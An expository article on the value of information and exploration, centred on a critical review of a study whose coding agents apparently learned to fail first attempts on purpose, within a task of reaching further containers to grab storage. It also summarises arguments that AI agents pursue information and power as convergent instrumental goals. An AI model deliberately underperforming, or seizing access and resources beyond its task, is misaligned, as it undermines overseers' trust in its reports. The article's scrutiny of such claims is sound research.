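# Giving Up Immediate Reward for Information: Strategies That Earn Nothing Now and Pay Later

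## Immediate return, information gain and the value of information

In decision theory, exploration means choosing an action for the information it will provide rather than the reward it will earn. A driver in an unfamiliar car who brakes hard on an empty road immediately loses a few seconds but learns how the car stops. The benefit comes later, and only if this knowledge changes how the driver drives. Exploitation means using what one already knows to earn reward. Control engineers have studied the conflict between the two since 1960 under the name dual control, which Alexander Fel'dbaum developed for controllers that must steer a system and experiment on it at the same time. Computer scientists call it the exploration–exploitation dilemma.

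### Agents, rewards and beliefs

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. An action's *immediate return* is the reward it brings at the step when the agent takes it.

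The whole run extends as far as the *horizon*, the number of later steps that count. Where there is no fixed end, theorists use a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward $j$ steps away by $\gamma^j$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step away, 0.81 two steps away, and about 0.35 ten steps away. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, a comparison of waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, mention that $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. An agent can then expect $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ further steps, which is nine when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

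The agent usually does not know how its environment produces rewards. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the different possibilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it makes observations.

The simplest setting with all these parts is the *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, so the options are called arms. Researchers often score a policy by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm.

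Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a bandit with one safe arm and one risky arm. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.5 in every round. The risky arm is either good and always pays 1, or bad and always pays 0, so a single pull reveals which it is. The agent starts with a belief of 0.2 that the risky arm is good.

Weaker evidence changes the agent's belief without making it certain. Suppose that before the first pull the agent gets a tip about the risky arm that is right 80% of the time, whichever type the arm is. A favourable tip arrives with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The arm is good in half of those cases, so the belief that it is good rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An unfavourable tip arrives with probability 0.68 and lowers the belief to about 0.06.

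### Information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty is Claude Shannon's entropy. For possibilities with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i .$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats when they are natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a settled question has an entropy of 0. The risky arm, at a belief of 0.2, has an entropy of −(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8), or about 0.72 bits.

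The *information gain* from an observation $Y$ about an unknown quantity $\theta$ is the expected reduction in the entropy of $\theta$, $H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_Y[H(\theta \mid Y)]$. A pull of the risky arm removes all the uncertainty, so its information gain is the full 0.72 bits.

A favourable tip moves the belief to 0.5 and raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the agent has learned something but is less sure than before. An unfavourable tip leaves about 0.32 bits. The two tips have probabilities 0.32 and 0.68, so the average entropy is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.54 bits, and the tip's information gain is about 0.18 bits. More generally, *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that observation lowers entropy on average, though not in every instance, and that the average reduction is zero only when the observation is statistically independent of the unknown quantity.

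The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this quantity in 1956 as a criterion for choosing between experiments. According to the history in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues, 2026), he did not at first intend it to measure an experiment's worth to someone with a decision to make.

### Value of information

A separate quantity, the *value of information*, measures how much an observation is worth. It is the expected increase in reward from being able to choose after the observation instead of before it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it as $\Delta = R - R_{\varnothing}$, where $R$ is the best expected performance of an agent that sees a signal and $R_{\varnothing}$ is the best expected performance without it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the idea back at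 least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, with later contributions by Morris DeGroot and Ronald Howard.

In a single round of the bandit, an agent with no further information about the risky arm pulls the safe one and gets 0.5. An agent that already knows the risky arm's type pulls it if it is good and otherwise pulls the safe one, for an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The value of the information for that round is the difference, 0.1.

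Information gain is therefore measured in bits or nats, while the value of information is measured in the same units as the reward, such as money, points or bytes of storage. Bits and nats "have no monetary value" (*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, 2014), and there is no fixed rate for converting them into units of reward.

The value of the tip depends on the safe arm's payoff. If only one round remains and the safe payoff is 0.5, a favourable tip raises the risky arm's expected payoff only to 0.5, and an unfavourable tip leaves the safe arm well ahead. The agent can expect 0.5 with or without the tip, so the tip's 0.18 bits are worth nothing. If the safe payoff were 0.4, the agent would switch to the risky arm after a favourable tip. Its expected reward across both outcomes would be 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.432, making the same 0.18 bits worth 0.032.

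For this reason *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information relative to a particular decision problem, meaning a set of available actions and their payoffs in each state of the world. The paper finds that if a second, separate decision also depends on the state, and its payoff adds to that of the first, the same information is worth at least as much as before. Each later round in the bandit is likewise one more decision that knowledge of the risky arm can improve, and each adds another 0.1.

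The two measures agree when the agent's task is to forecast the unknown quantity and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that the value of an observation is then its information gain. For the risky arm, with logarithms to base 2, the expected score rises from −0.72 before a pull to 0 after it, a difference of 0.72. The agreement depends on the logarithm. Manathunga and colleagues cite José Bernardo's 1979 result that, under mild conditions, logarithmic scoring is the only kind that both rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability given to what actually happened.

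Outside forecasting, someone has to convert the value of information into the same units as its cost. Manathunga and colleagues point out that an analyst needs this conversion, into dollars for instance, to find the sample size with the greatest value net of cost. This is manageable for a factory inspector who samples a batch of goods for defects and then accepts or rejects it. It is much harder in disease surveillance, because nobody knows in advance all the ways better figures will improve health.

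Their own method avoids the conversion by setting a target precision and looking for the cheapest sample likely to reach it. When they replayed a series of COVID-19 antibody surveys among Canadian blood donors, the estimates' 90% intervals were at most 0.10 wide in 94% of the region-and-week combinations that had samples. This is a sensible way to run a survey, but it doesn't determine whether that much precision was worth the cost, and an agent that must give up reward to learn has to decide that.

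### When a try pays for itself

In the bandit the conversion is easy, because the loss and the gain are both measured in reward. If the agent pulls the risky arm in the first round, it can expect 0.2 instead of 0.5, which is 0.3 less. What it learns raises its expected reward by 0.1 in every later round. Three later rounds exactly make up the expected loss, and with more than three, trying the risky arm gives a higher expected total reward.

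If the agent instead spends the first round on a pure test of the risky arm, it learns the arm's type but earns nothing. A pull would have given the same information, but with the test the agent gives up the full 0.5 in immediate reward and needs more than five later rounds to come out ahead.

| First round | Expected reward in that round | Expected reward in each later round | Expected total over ten rounds | Beats the safe arm if |
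|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm, and safe ever after | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | – |
| Risky arm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 | more than 3 later rounds, or $\gamma$ > 0.75 |
| Pure test | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | more than 5 later rounds, or $\gamma$ > 0.833 |

These averages don't show how often exploring leaves the agent worse off. Four times out of five, an agent that tries the risky arm ends up with 4.5 over ten rounds, half a point less than if it had never tried. One time in five it ends up with 10. Finding nothing doesn't make the try a mistake, because the agent had to decide based on the odds it had beforehand.

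Regret gives the same ranking. If the risky arm is good, an agent that stays with the safe arm loses 0.5 in every round. Its expected regret is therefore 0.1 per round, and the total grows with the length of the game. An agent that tries the risky arm first loses 0.5 only once, and only if the arm is bad, so its total expected regret is 0.4 regardless of the game's length.

Tannira and Bettencourt give the condition in general form. Write $F_s$ for the safe payoff and $\psi$ for the probability that the risky arm is good, with $\psi < F_s < 1$. The try costs $\Delta = F_s - \psi$ and brings an expected $D = \psi(1 - F_s)$ in each later round. With discounting and no fixed end, exploration pays when

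$$\sum_{j \geq 1} \gamma^j D = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, D > \Delta, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + D}.$$

With the figures above, the threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The pure test gives up all of $F_s$, which raises the threshold to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833. If the discount factor is the chance that the game continues, a factor of 0.75 gives an average of three further rounds and 0.833 gives an average of five, so the discounted answers match those for a fixed number of rounds.

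Tannira and Bettencourt treat the try as an investment. The agent puts in 0.3 and draws 0.1 per round, a return of one third per step, and it should invest if its discounting demands a lower return than that. They also restate the condition through the Gittins index, which is the safe payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between the two arms:

$$\nu = \frac{\psi}{1 - \gamma + \gamma\psi}.$$

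At a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\psi$ of 0.2, the index is about 0.71. A patient agent should therefore try an arm with an expected payoff of 0.2 even when the alternative is a guaranteed 0.7 per round. At a discount factor of 0 the index falls to 0.2, and the agent compares immediate returns and nothing else. (Tannira and Bettencourt call the difference $\nu - \psi$ "the value of information". It measures how far the safe payoff may exceed the risky arm's expected payoff before a try stops being worthwhile, which is a different quantity from the expected increase in reward defined above.)

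All of this assumes that one pull reveals whether the arm is good. If a good arm sometimes returned 0 and a bad one sometimes returned 1, the agent would have to decide after every pull whether to keep testing, and a single comparison of the reward given up with the later benefit would no longer be enough.

### Direct and instrumental strategies

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of behaviour to describe coding agents whose programs kept failing at the first attempt. A *direct strategy* earns reward when the agent carries it out. An *instrumental strategy* earns little or nothing at the time, but reveals information that improves later choices. In the bandit, pulling the safe arm is direct and the pure test is instrumental. Pulling the risky arm is partly both, since it earns an expected 0.2 and also reveals the arm's type.

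Here, "instrumental" means only that an action is useful because of what the agent learns from it. In writing on AI safety, the word often refers to the pursuit of power, where an agent gathers money, computing resources or influence because these help with almost any goal.

That also separates instrumental strategies from ordinary investment. A company that spends a year building a factory earns nothing from it at first and more later, but the factory raises output whether or not anyone learned anything during construction. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if the agent never saw the result. An agent that pulled the risky arm without seeing the result would still assign probability 0.2 to the arm being good, so it would return to the safe arm and miss the extra 0.1 per round. Low reward followed by high reward is therefore weak evidence on its own that an agent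 gave up reward for information. The agent could equally have built something, or failed at first and improved with practice. Ruling these out requires knowing whether the observation changed the agent's later choices.

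## Coding agents whose first attempts fail

Dodgson and colleagues trained small language models on records of the models' own successes. As training progressed, more of the models' code ran, but their first attempts at a program almost never worked. The team concluded that the models were failing on purpose because the error messages helped them write better code afterwards. If so, the models were giving up immediate success for information, although nobody had asked them to or directly rewarded them for it. The published figures are inconclusive, and some are evidence against this explanation.

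### How the models trained

The agents all ran on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an Alibaba language model with about 7 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Their task was to free storage space in a simulated computer system. A script generated each system as a network of containers, which are isolated Linux environments with their own files, permissions and passwords. An agent started with access to one container and had to work out how to reach the others. Once it had taken all the space it could get or had damaged the system beyond use, the script generated a new system.

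Each run followed a fixed series of prompts. A system prompt set the overall goal. An exploration prompt listed what the model had recently learned about its surroundings and instructed it to learn something new, which it did by writing and running code. The model then listed strategies for gaining space, and an execution prompt instructed it to write code for one of them. If the exploration or execution code produced an error, the surrounding program sent the code back to the model with the error message. The model had three attempts to fix the code before the run ended and a new one began. A run without errors produced three records, one each for exploration, strategy and execution, and every correction added another.

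The team kept only the runs that ended with a net gain in space. It credited the whole gain to every prompt and response in the run, without working out which steps had produced it. If a model's first program crashed and its second freed 20 gigabytes, both programs went into the training data with credit for the 20 gigabytes. Dodgson and colleagues chose equal credit partly so that the models would learn debugging techniques that take several steps.

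After about 4,500 records, the team fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the recorded responses. They also tried methods that learn from rewards or from preferences between answers, but found imitation the most stable. They mixed in 500 older records from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to keep the model's general skills from fading. The new version then generated the next 4,500 records. The team trained every version from the original Qwen model, so a habit could pass from one version to the next only through the data.

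The team ran three copies of this process, called Terese, Miri and Katalin, and treated them alike up to version 5. After that, Terese trained on all the data its earlier versions had produced. Together with the Stack Exchange records added in each round, that came to 60,000 records by version 13. Miri trained only on data from the three most recent versions. Katalin trained on three datasets from earlier versions that had performed well. The paper describes the measure of performance in one place as the share of code that ran and in another as the space freed.

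### What happened to the first attempts

Dodgson and colleagues tracked coding accuracy with two measures. One is the percentage of code blocks that "successfully compiled and run". The other is *pass@1*, which normally means the share of tasks on which the first piece of code runs correctly. They measured both online, during the long runs that produced training data, and offline, in three separate sets of 100 iterations whose data they did not reuse. These are the figures for ten of Terese's thirteen versions:

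| Terese version | Code that ran, online | pass@1, online | pass@1, offline | Space freed, online | Space freed, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 21% | 11% | 18% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 77% | 47% | 44% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 87% | 55% | 51% | 13.7% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 16% | 12% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 72% | 0% | 0% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 84% | 0% | 8% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| 9 | 90% | 0% | 31% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
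| 10 | 94% | 0% | 21% | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| 11 | 93% | 0% | 35% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| 13 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 16.9% | 16.6% |

Online, Terese's pass@1 rose from 11% to 55% by version 3, then fell to zero at version 6 and stayed there. Katalin's also reached zero at version 6 and never recovered. Miri's fell to zero at version 4, returned to 23% at version 5, and later moved between zero and 19%.

The models could still program. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the original Qwen model solved 77.6% on the first try, and the three final versions solved between 74.1% and 75.6%. Their first attempts at the storage task failed because of something specific to that task, or to the way the team ran and scored it.

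### The case for deliberate failure

Dodgson and colleagues argue that a model in this setting does better to write a plausible but imperfect program quickly, then use the error message to improve it. Debugging carried no penalty, so a failed first attempt gave the model extra turns to experiment. They describe this as trading failure for information, and formalise the trade as an inequality between future gains with and without the information. They believe the models reached working solutions faster overall than they would have with a perfect first attempt, and were confident enough of this to drop coding accuracy from their combined performance score.

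The incentive is plausible. The model lost almost nothing when its first attempt failed, because it could still free the same space with its second program, whereas the agent in the bandit gave up a full round's reward to run a pure test. Information from a failed first attempt therefore needs to improve later choices only slightly to be worth having.

Some of the figures also fit. Terese's online performance rose from 13.4% to 17.6% of available space in the version where its pass@1 first fell to zero. In the Katalin lineage, pass@1 fell from 21% to 11% over the first five versions while the space freed rose from 4.5% to 13.2%.

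Some failures teach an agent more than others. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but often only after much trial and error. One model, mimo-v2.6-pro, received 468 rejections for invalid sites before it succeeded with seven placement commands. Many errors also give no immediate sign that something is wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. A program that crashes at once gives the agent more information than most failures do, so the proposed strategy at least targets the right kind of error.

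### Whether the failures brought the gains

Most of the improvement in the Terese lineage came before the models began failing first, so failing first was probably not the main cause. Between versions 1 and 3, while first attempts were becoming more reliable, the space freed online rose by 11.2 percentage points, out of a total rise of 14.4 points from version 1 to version 13. The share of code that ran went from 21% to 77% in the first round of training, which suggests that the early gains came largely from learning to write code that worked in these containers.

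A test on a Windows-based system gave a similar result. The original Qwen model freed 3.6% of the space, Terese version 2 freed 13.7%, and version 13 freed 15.7%. Version 2, whose first attempts worked almost half the time on the original task, achieved more than four fifths of version 13's improvement over the original model.

The online jump at version 6 is also hard to see in the offline runs, where Terese went from 12.8% to 13.6% (95% confidence interval about ±4 points). Offline performance rose later, to 16.6% at version 13, so there was still room to improve. But it didn't closely track the failures. Version 10 had the best offline result, 17.1%, with a pass@1 of 21%.

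The offline pass@1 figures are also evidence against the idea that training built deliberate failure into the model's weights. If it had, the failure should appear whenever the same model does the same task. Terese version 11 never passed at the first attempt online, yet it passed 35% of the time offline, in containers generated by the same code. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so something else must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps a setting, the state of the containers or the way the program scored an attempt. The offline averages come from only three sets of runs, and some have very wide intervals, but those for versions 9 and 11 are clearly above zero.

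Katalin kept failing its first attempts even as its overall results got worse. Its pass@1 was zero both online and offline from version 6 on, while the space it freed online fell from 13.9% at version 11 to 6.2% at version 12 and 4.5% at version 13, the same figure it started with. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the collapse to Katalin's training data, which mixed incompatible strategies from different periods. They may be right, and a model that is deteriorating for other reasons can still keep a useful habit. Versions 12 and 13 trained on the same three datasets, so their results look more like two outcomes of the same bad training mix than a continuing decline. Still, a pass@1 of zero isn't by itself evidence of more sophisticated learning, since a model that has lost all its gains can have the same score.

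Comparisons between the lineages need similar care. At version 3 all three had received the same treatment, yet their online pass@1 scores were 55%, 9% and 10%. With only one lineage for each training method, we can't tell how much of a later difference came from the method rather than chance.

### A problem with the two measures

The table also gives Terese version 10 a pass@1 of zero but shows 94% of its code blocks running, which is odd. If every first attempt fails, at most half of the blocks can run, and the share is lower if some fixes take two or three tries. Even if pass@1 covered only the execution stage and every exploration program worked immediately, a run would contain three blocks, of which two ran, so the share could not exceed 67%.

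The two numbers therefore can't both have their obvious meanings, and the paper defines neither. The 94% may be the share of coding tasks that ended with a working program, however many tries it took. In that case the models had become very good at repairing code within three attempts, and the zeros could still be accurate. Or the scoring program may have counted some first attempts as failures even though they ran, for example because they printed a warning about a file they couldn't open.

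### Other ways to get a zero

Equal credit could explain the failed first attempts without deliberate failure. A broken first program from a successful run entered the training data as an example to imitate, and nothing in the data marked it as worse than the program that fixed it. Because debugging carried no penalty, the filter also put little pressure on the models to get things right the first time. The models could have learned to make broken first attempts through imitation, even if the habit neither helped nor hurt their final results.

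Training only on successes is known to cause problems of this kind. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge whether code is correct, found that training on both good and bad answers generally worked better than training on good ones alone. The storage experiment labelled some bad examples as good, which goes a step further than leaving them out.

Simple imitation doesn't explain the zeros very well either. Terese version 6 trained on the output of versions 1 to 5, whose online pass@1 averaged 32%. If the runs that passed the filter were typical, about a third of the first attempts in its training data worked. A model that imitated them faithfully would pass about as often, but version 6 never passed. The filter could have raised the share of failures, but only if runs that began with a failure were more likely to gain space than runs that began with working code, as Dodgson and colleagues'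 explanation would predict. Even then, almost every run that passed the filter would have had to start with a failure for the pass rate to fall to zero in one step.

Miri is even harder to fit into this account. Version 4 had a pass@1 of zero. Version 5 trained on the same data plus version 4's output, in which no first attempt had passed. Its pass@1 rose to 23%, although a habit that spreads through successful examples should have become stronger.

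An exact zero would be less surprising if the first attempts all had the same formatting error, such as a stray line of text before the code, a missing import or a cut-off ending, because that would make every program fail. The team describes the first attempts as quick and imperfect drafts, but such drafts would still work now and then. The published training settings suggest one possible source of a shared error. They list a maximum length of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and if the software cut off longer examples at that point, the models would have trained on some programs with no ending.

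*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) gives evidence that agents can learn surface habits of this sort from fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned agents on records of completed tasks, then renamed the commands they had to use. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B model's score fell from 51 to 36.5 after one such change, while the same model without fine-tuning went from 46 to 47. On a simulated shopping site, a fine-tuned agent kept issuing the command "click" even after the environment had replaced it with "press" in its list of valid actions. Models without the fine-tuning almost never made that mistake.

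There is also evidence against a formatting fault. The team's software removed the formatting marks that language models often put around code, both in this test and in the HumanEval test, where the models' first attempts mostly worked. A fault would have to be specific to the storage prompts and disappear when the model received its own code back with an error message. That is possible, since a correction prompt looks quite different from the original request, but nobody has shown that it happened.

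Dodgson and colleagues didn't measure information gain or report what kinds of errors the first attempts produced. The model could learn something about the container from an error about a locked folder or a missing program, but an error about a missing bracket would reveal only a mistake in its own code. Either error would help the model write its second program, so the improvement on second attempts is no evidence that the model failed the first time in order to get the error message.

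Calling the information-seeking uninstructed is also an overstatement, because the exploration prompt instructed the models to learn something new in every run. A predecessor of the system, described in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025), had a separate agent for gathering information about the environment. No prompt instructed the models to fail, but a model that had a stage for investigating its environment had less reason to learn about it by crashing.

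### Experiments that would decide it

The easiest check requires no new training. Someone with the logs could read a few hundred of the failed first attempts and sort the errors by type. The predecessor system parsed and compiled each program before running it, to catch syntax errors. Doing the same for every first attempt would show how many were malformed. Someone could also use the logs to compare runs of the same version in similar containers, and check whether those that began with a failure went on to free more space than those that began with working code. If they didn't, there would be no reason to expect the filter to favour runs that began with a failure.

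The team could run a stronger test by retraining the models from the start with the same three correction attempts, but with each error message replaced by a bare statement that the code had failed. If the models fail in order to read the messages, they should stop once there is nothing to read, and if they don't, something else is the cause. Removing the messages only after training and seeing performance fall would not be enough, because error messages also help models fix accidental mistakes.

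Training on the same successful runs with the broken programs left out would test the imitation account. If pass@1 recovered and the models freed just as much space, the failures were a by-product of equal credit. If the models freed less space, the failures had helped them free it.

No run in the experiment penalised debugging or removed it, although the team's explanation depends on debugging carrying no penalty. Taking some storage from the agent for each failed attempt would show whether a penalty changes how often it fails. This test alone would be less decisive than hiding the messages, because a penalty would also help to weed out failures with no purpose. Testing several penalty sizes would be more informative, because a model that fails in order to get information should keep doing so as long as the information is worth more than the storage it loses. Each variant of the experiment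 would also need several lineages, because three identically treated ones had drifted far apart by version 3.

Dodgson and colleagues announced a companion paper with a more flexible design, in which the model chooses whether to explore, take space or repair code, and its weights update every 100 iterations. The paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Its design would give their explanation a fair test, because a model that can explore at any time does not have to write broken code in order to explore.

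## The formula for the trade-off and where it breaks

The idea that coding agents fail on purpose depends on the more general claim that a strategy which earns nothing now can raise later returns by revealing information. Dodgson and colleagues write this claim as an inequality. The inequality can't hold on average as written, but a small change turns it into a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

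### The published inequality

Let $y$ be the strategy the agent carries out now and $y'$ a later one. The environment is in state $E_t$ now and in state $E_{t'}$ when the later strategy runs. $\Delta R(y', E_{t'})$ is the storage space that $y'$ gains, and $\mathcal{I}(y, E_t)$ is the information that $y$ reveals. An instrumental strategy gains almost nothing itself but may satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{E_{t'} \mid \mathcal{I}(y,E_t)}\left[\Delta R(y',E_{t'})\right] > \mathbb{E}_{E_{t'}}\left[\Delta R(y',E_{t'})\right].$$

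In words, the later strategy's expected gain with the information from $y$ exceeds its expected gain without it.

The trouble is that the same $y'$ appears on both sides. Suppose the agent in the bandit is going to pull the risky arm whatever the tip. The arm's expected payoff is 0.5 after a favourable tip and about 0.06 after an unfavourable one. Weighted by the probabilities of the two tips, the average is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.06, or 0.2, the same as before the tip. This is an instance of the law of total expectation. For any fixed strategy $y'$ with return $R(y')$, and any observation $o$ that leaves the environment as it was,

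$$\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[R(y') \mid o] = \mathbb{E}[R(y')].$$

If one possible observation would raise the expected return of a fixed plan, another must lower it. The published inequality can hold after good news, but it then holds even for an agent that ignores the news and gains nothing from it.

It can also hold on average if $y$ changes the environment. For example, a program that deletes some old logs and then crashes may make the container easier to clear, so the next program frees more space whether or not the model reads the error message. This is ordinary investment, like building the factory, and it could have happened in the storage experiment because every program could alter the files it touched.

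Dodgson and colleagues probably meant $y'$ to stand for whatever the model writes next, which would depend on the error message. That is sensible, but the formula then needs a different later strategy for each observation.

### Letting the later choice depend on the observation

The repaired version is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_{y'} \mathbb{E}[R(y') \mid o]\right] \;\geq\; \max_{y'} \mathbb{E}[R(y')].$$

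The left side is what the agent expects to earn if it sees the observation before picking the strategy with the highest expected return, and the right side is what it expects to earn if it picks without seeing the observation. The difference is the value of information.

Let $y^*$ be the best choice without the observation. Whatever the agent observes, $y^*$ is still available, so the best choice after seeing $o$ has an expected return of at least $\mathbb{E}[R(y^*) \mid o]$. By the law of total expectation, the average of this lower bound over all observations is $\mathbb{E}[R(y^*)]$, the right-hand side.

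The two sides are equal if one choice is best after every possible observation, and otherwise the left side is larger. So the agent gains only if some observation would change its choice. That is why the tip had no value when the safe arm gave a reward of 0.5 and one round remained.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the result with a tax analogy. Suppose the US government wants to maximise the country's total net income and must choose from a menu of tax regimes. If it can choose a separate regime for each state, it will do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country, since it could always pick the same one everywhere. The states correspond to observations and the tax regimes to actions.

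The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages he never published.

### What the theorem assumes

The information has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. Making the observation must also leave the facts relevant to the decision unchanged. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check, so when it is needed he is sure it was dry, but it has already burnt. Running a program to see whether it works has the same problem if the program fills up the disk before it crashes.

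The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every experiment and then picks the worst option available. A language model can fall short of the theorem's ideal in more ordinary ways, by misreading an error message or by reading it correctly and repeating the mistake.

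The proof also relies on the agent's freedom to ignore what it learns. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.7 and the agent has to follow the tip, pulling the risky arm if the tip is favourable and the safe arm if it isn't. Its expected reward is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.7 = 0.636. Without the tip, it would have pulled the safe arm and got 0.7. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can also have a negative value for agents that can't settle on one set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across several, if they have to act on a signal. In the storage experiment, a prompt told the model to correct any program that had failed. This left the model less free to drop a bad plan, even when the error message was good evidence that it should.

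In Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample, an agent learns something without knowing exactly what it has learned. A clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. With a glance, the agent can locate the hand only to within one position on either side. It can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the agent gives each a probability of one half and rightly buys neither. If the hand points to 53, a glance narrows the possibilities to 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. The agent now gives "even" a probability of two thirds, buys that bet and loses. It would buy the losing bet at every position, so an agent that knows how its eyesight works would refuse to look.

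Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a blurred glance gives evidence of this kind. They conclude that the advice to look before you leap should be replaced by the narrower rule of making what you do depend on the answer to a question. That matches the repaired inequality, in which all the benefit comes from choosing differently after different observations.

The theorem can fail in other ways too. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that gathering information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond to it. The theorem can also fail when an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box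 alone. An agent that treats its choice as evidence takes only the closed box, because taking both would be a sign that the closed one is empty. Skyrms points out that this agent would presumably refuse a free look inside. Whatever it saw, it would then take both boxes, and that would be a sign that the million isn't there. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false". The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions.

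### Information as a goal for almost any agent

Good's theorem holds whatever the agent's goals are. Tarsney (2025) uses closely related reasoning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to argue that information is useful for almost any final goal, which makes acquiring it what writers on AI safety call a convergent instrumental goal.

Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries open to the agent, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose that one of two closed boxes contains a prize and the agent must take one. Without information, every strategy gives the agent a 50% chance of the prize. If the agent can look first, it can make sure of getting the prize or avoiding it, or choose at random to get any probability in between. The 50% lottery is still available, because the agent can ignore what it saw. Looking first helps both an agent that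 wants the prize and one that wants to avoid it.

Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries. To apply this to agents with unknown goals, Tarsney imagines drawing an agent's preferences at random. The draw favours no outcome and rules out only complete indifference. If one option offers all the lotteries of another and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

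The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects to a similar argument about power because "cost-free" abilities are useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the results also apply to what agents will give up. If the set of lotteries grows in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all will accept some small risk of a worse outcome to get the larger set.

But the argument can't determine how large a risk or price is worth accepting. Suppose the agent must pay a dollar to look in the boxes. If it pays, it can secure the prize, but it gives up the 50% chance of having both the prize and the dollar. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so the argument that information expands an agent's options no longer predicts whether it will look. That depends on how much it wants the prize compared with the dollar. Tarsney concedes that information is almost never free and that most choices involve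 such trade-offs.

### Adding the price and the horizon

Once information has a price, the comparison made earlier for the risky arm extends to any instrumental strategy. Let $r_d$ be the expected immediate return of the best direct strategy and $r_y$ that of the instrumental one. Suppose the direct strategy reveals nothing, and the information from $y$ is worth $V$ in each of $n$ later decisions. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the instrumental strategy pays when

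$$r_d - r_y \;<\; V \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma^j .$$

Tannira and Bettencourt's condition for the risky arm is the formula's case with no fixed end. If the direct strategy also reveals something, $V$ should include only the extra value of what $y$ reveals.

Several algorithms use a version of this comparison at every step. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) describes one that was first presented in 1999. For each action, the method estimates how much an agent would gain by learning the action's true long-run value, then subtracts the expected loss from taking it instead of the one that currently looks best. The agent chooses the action with the highest result. If it is already confident about all its options, it expects no gain from learning more and takes the one that looks best. The method assumes that a single try reveals an action's value completely, so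 the estimated gain is an upper limit on what one try is worth if the agent stops learning afterwards.

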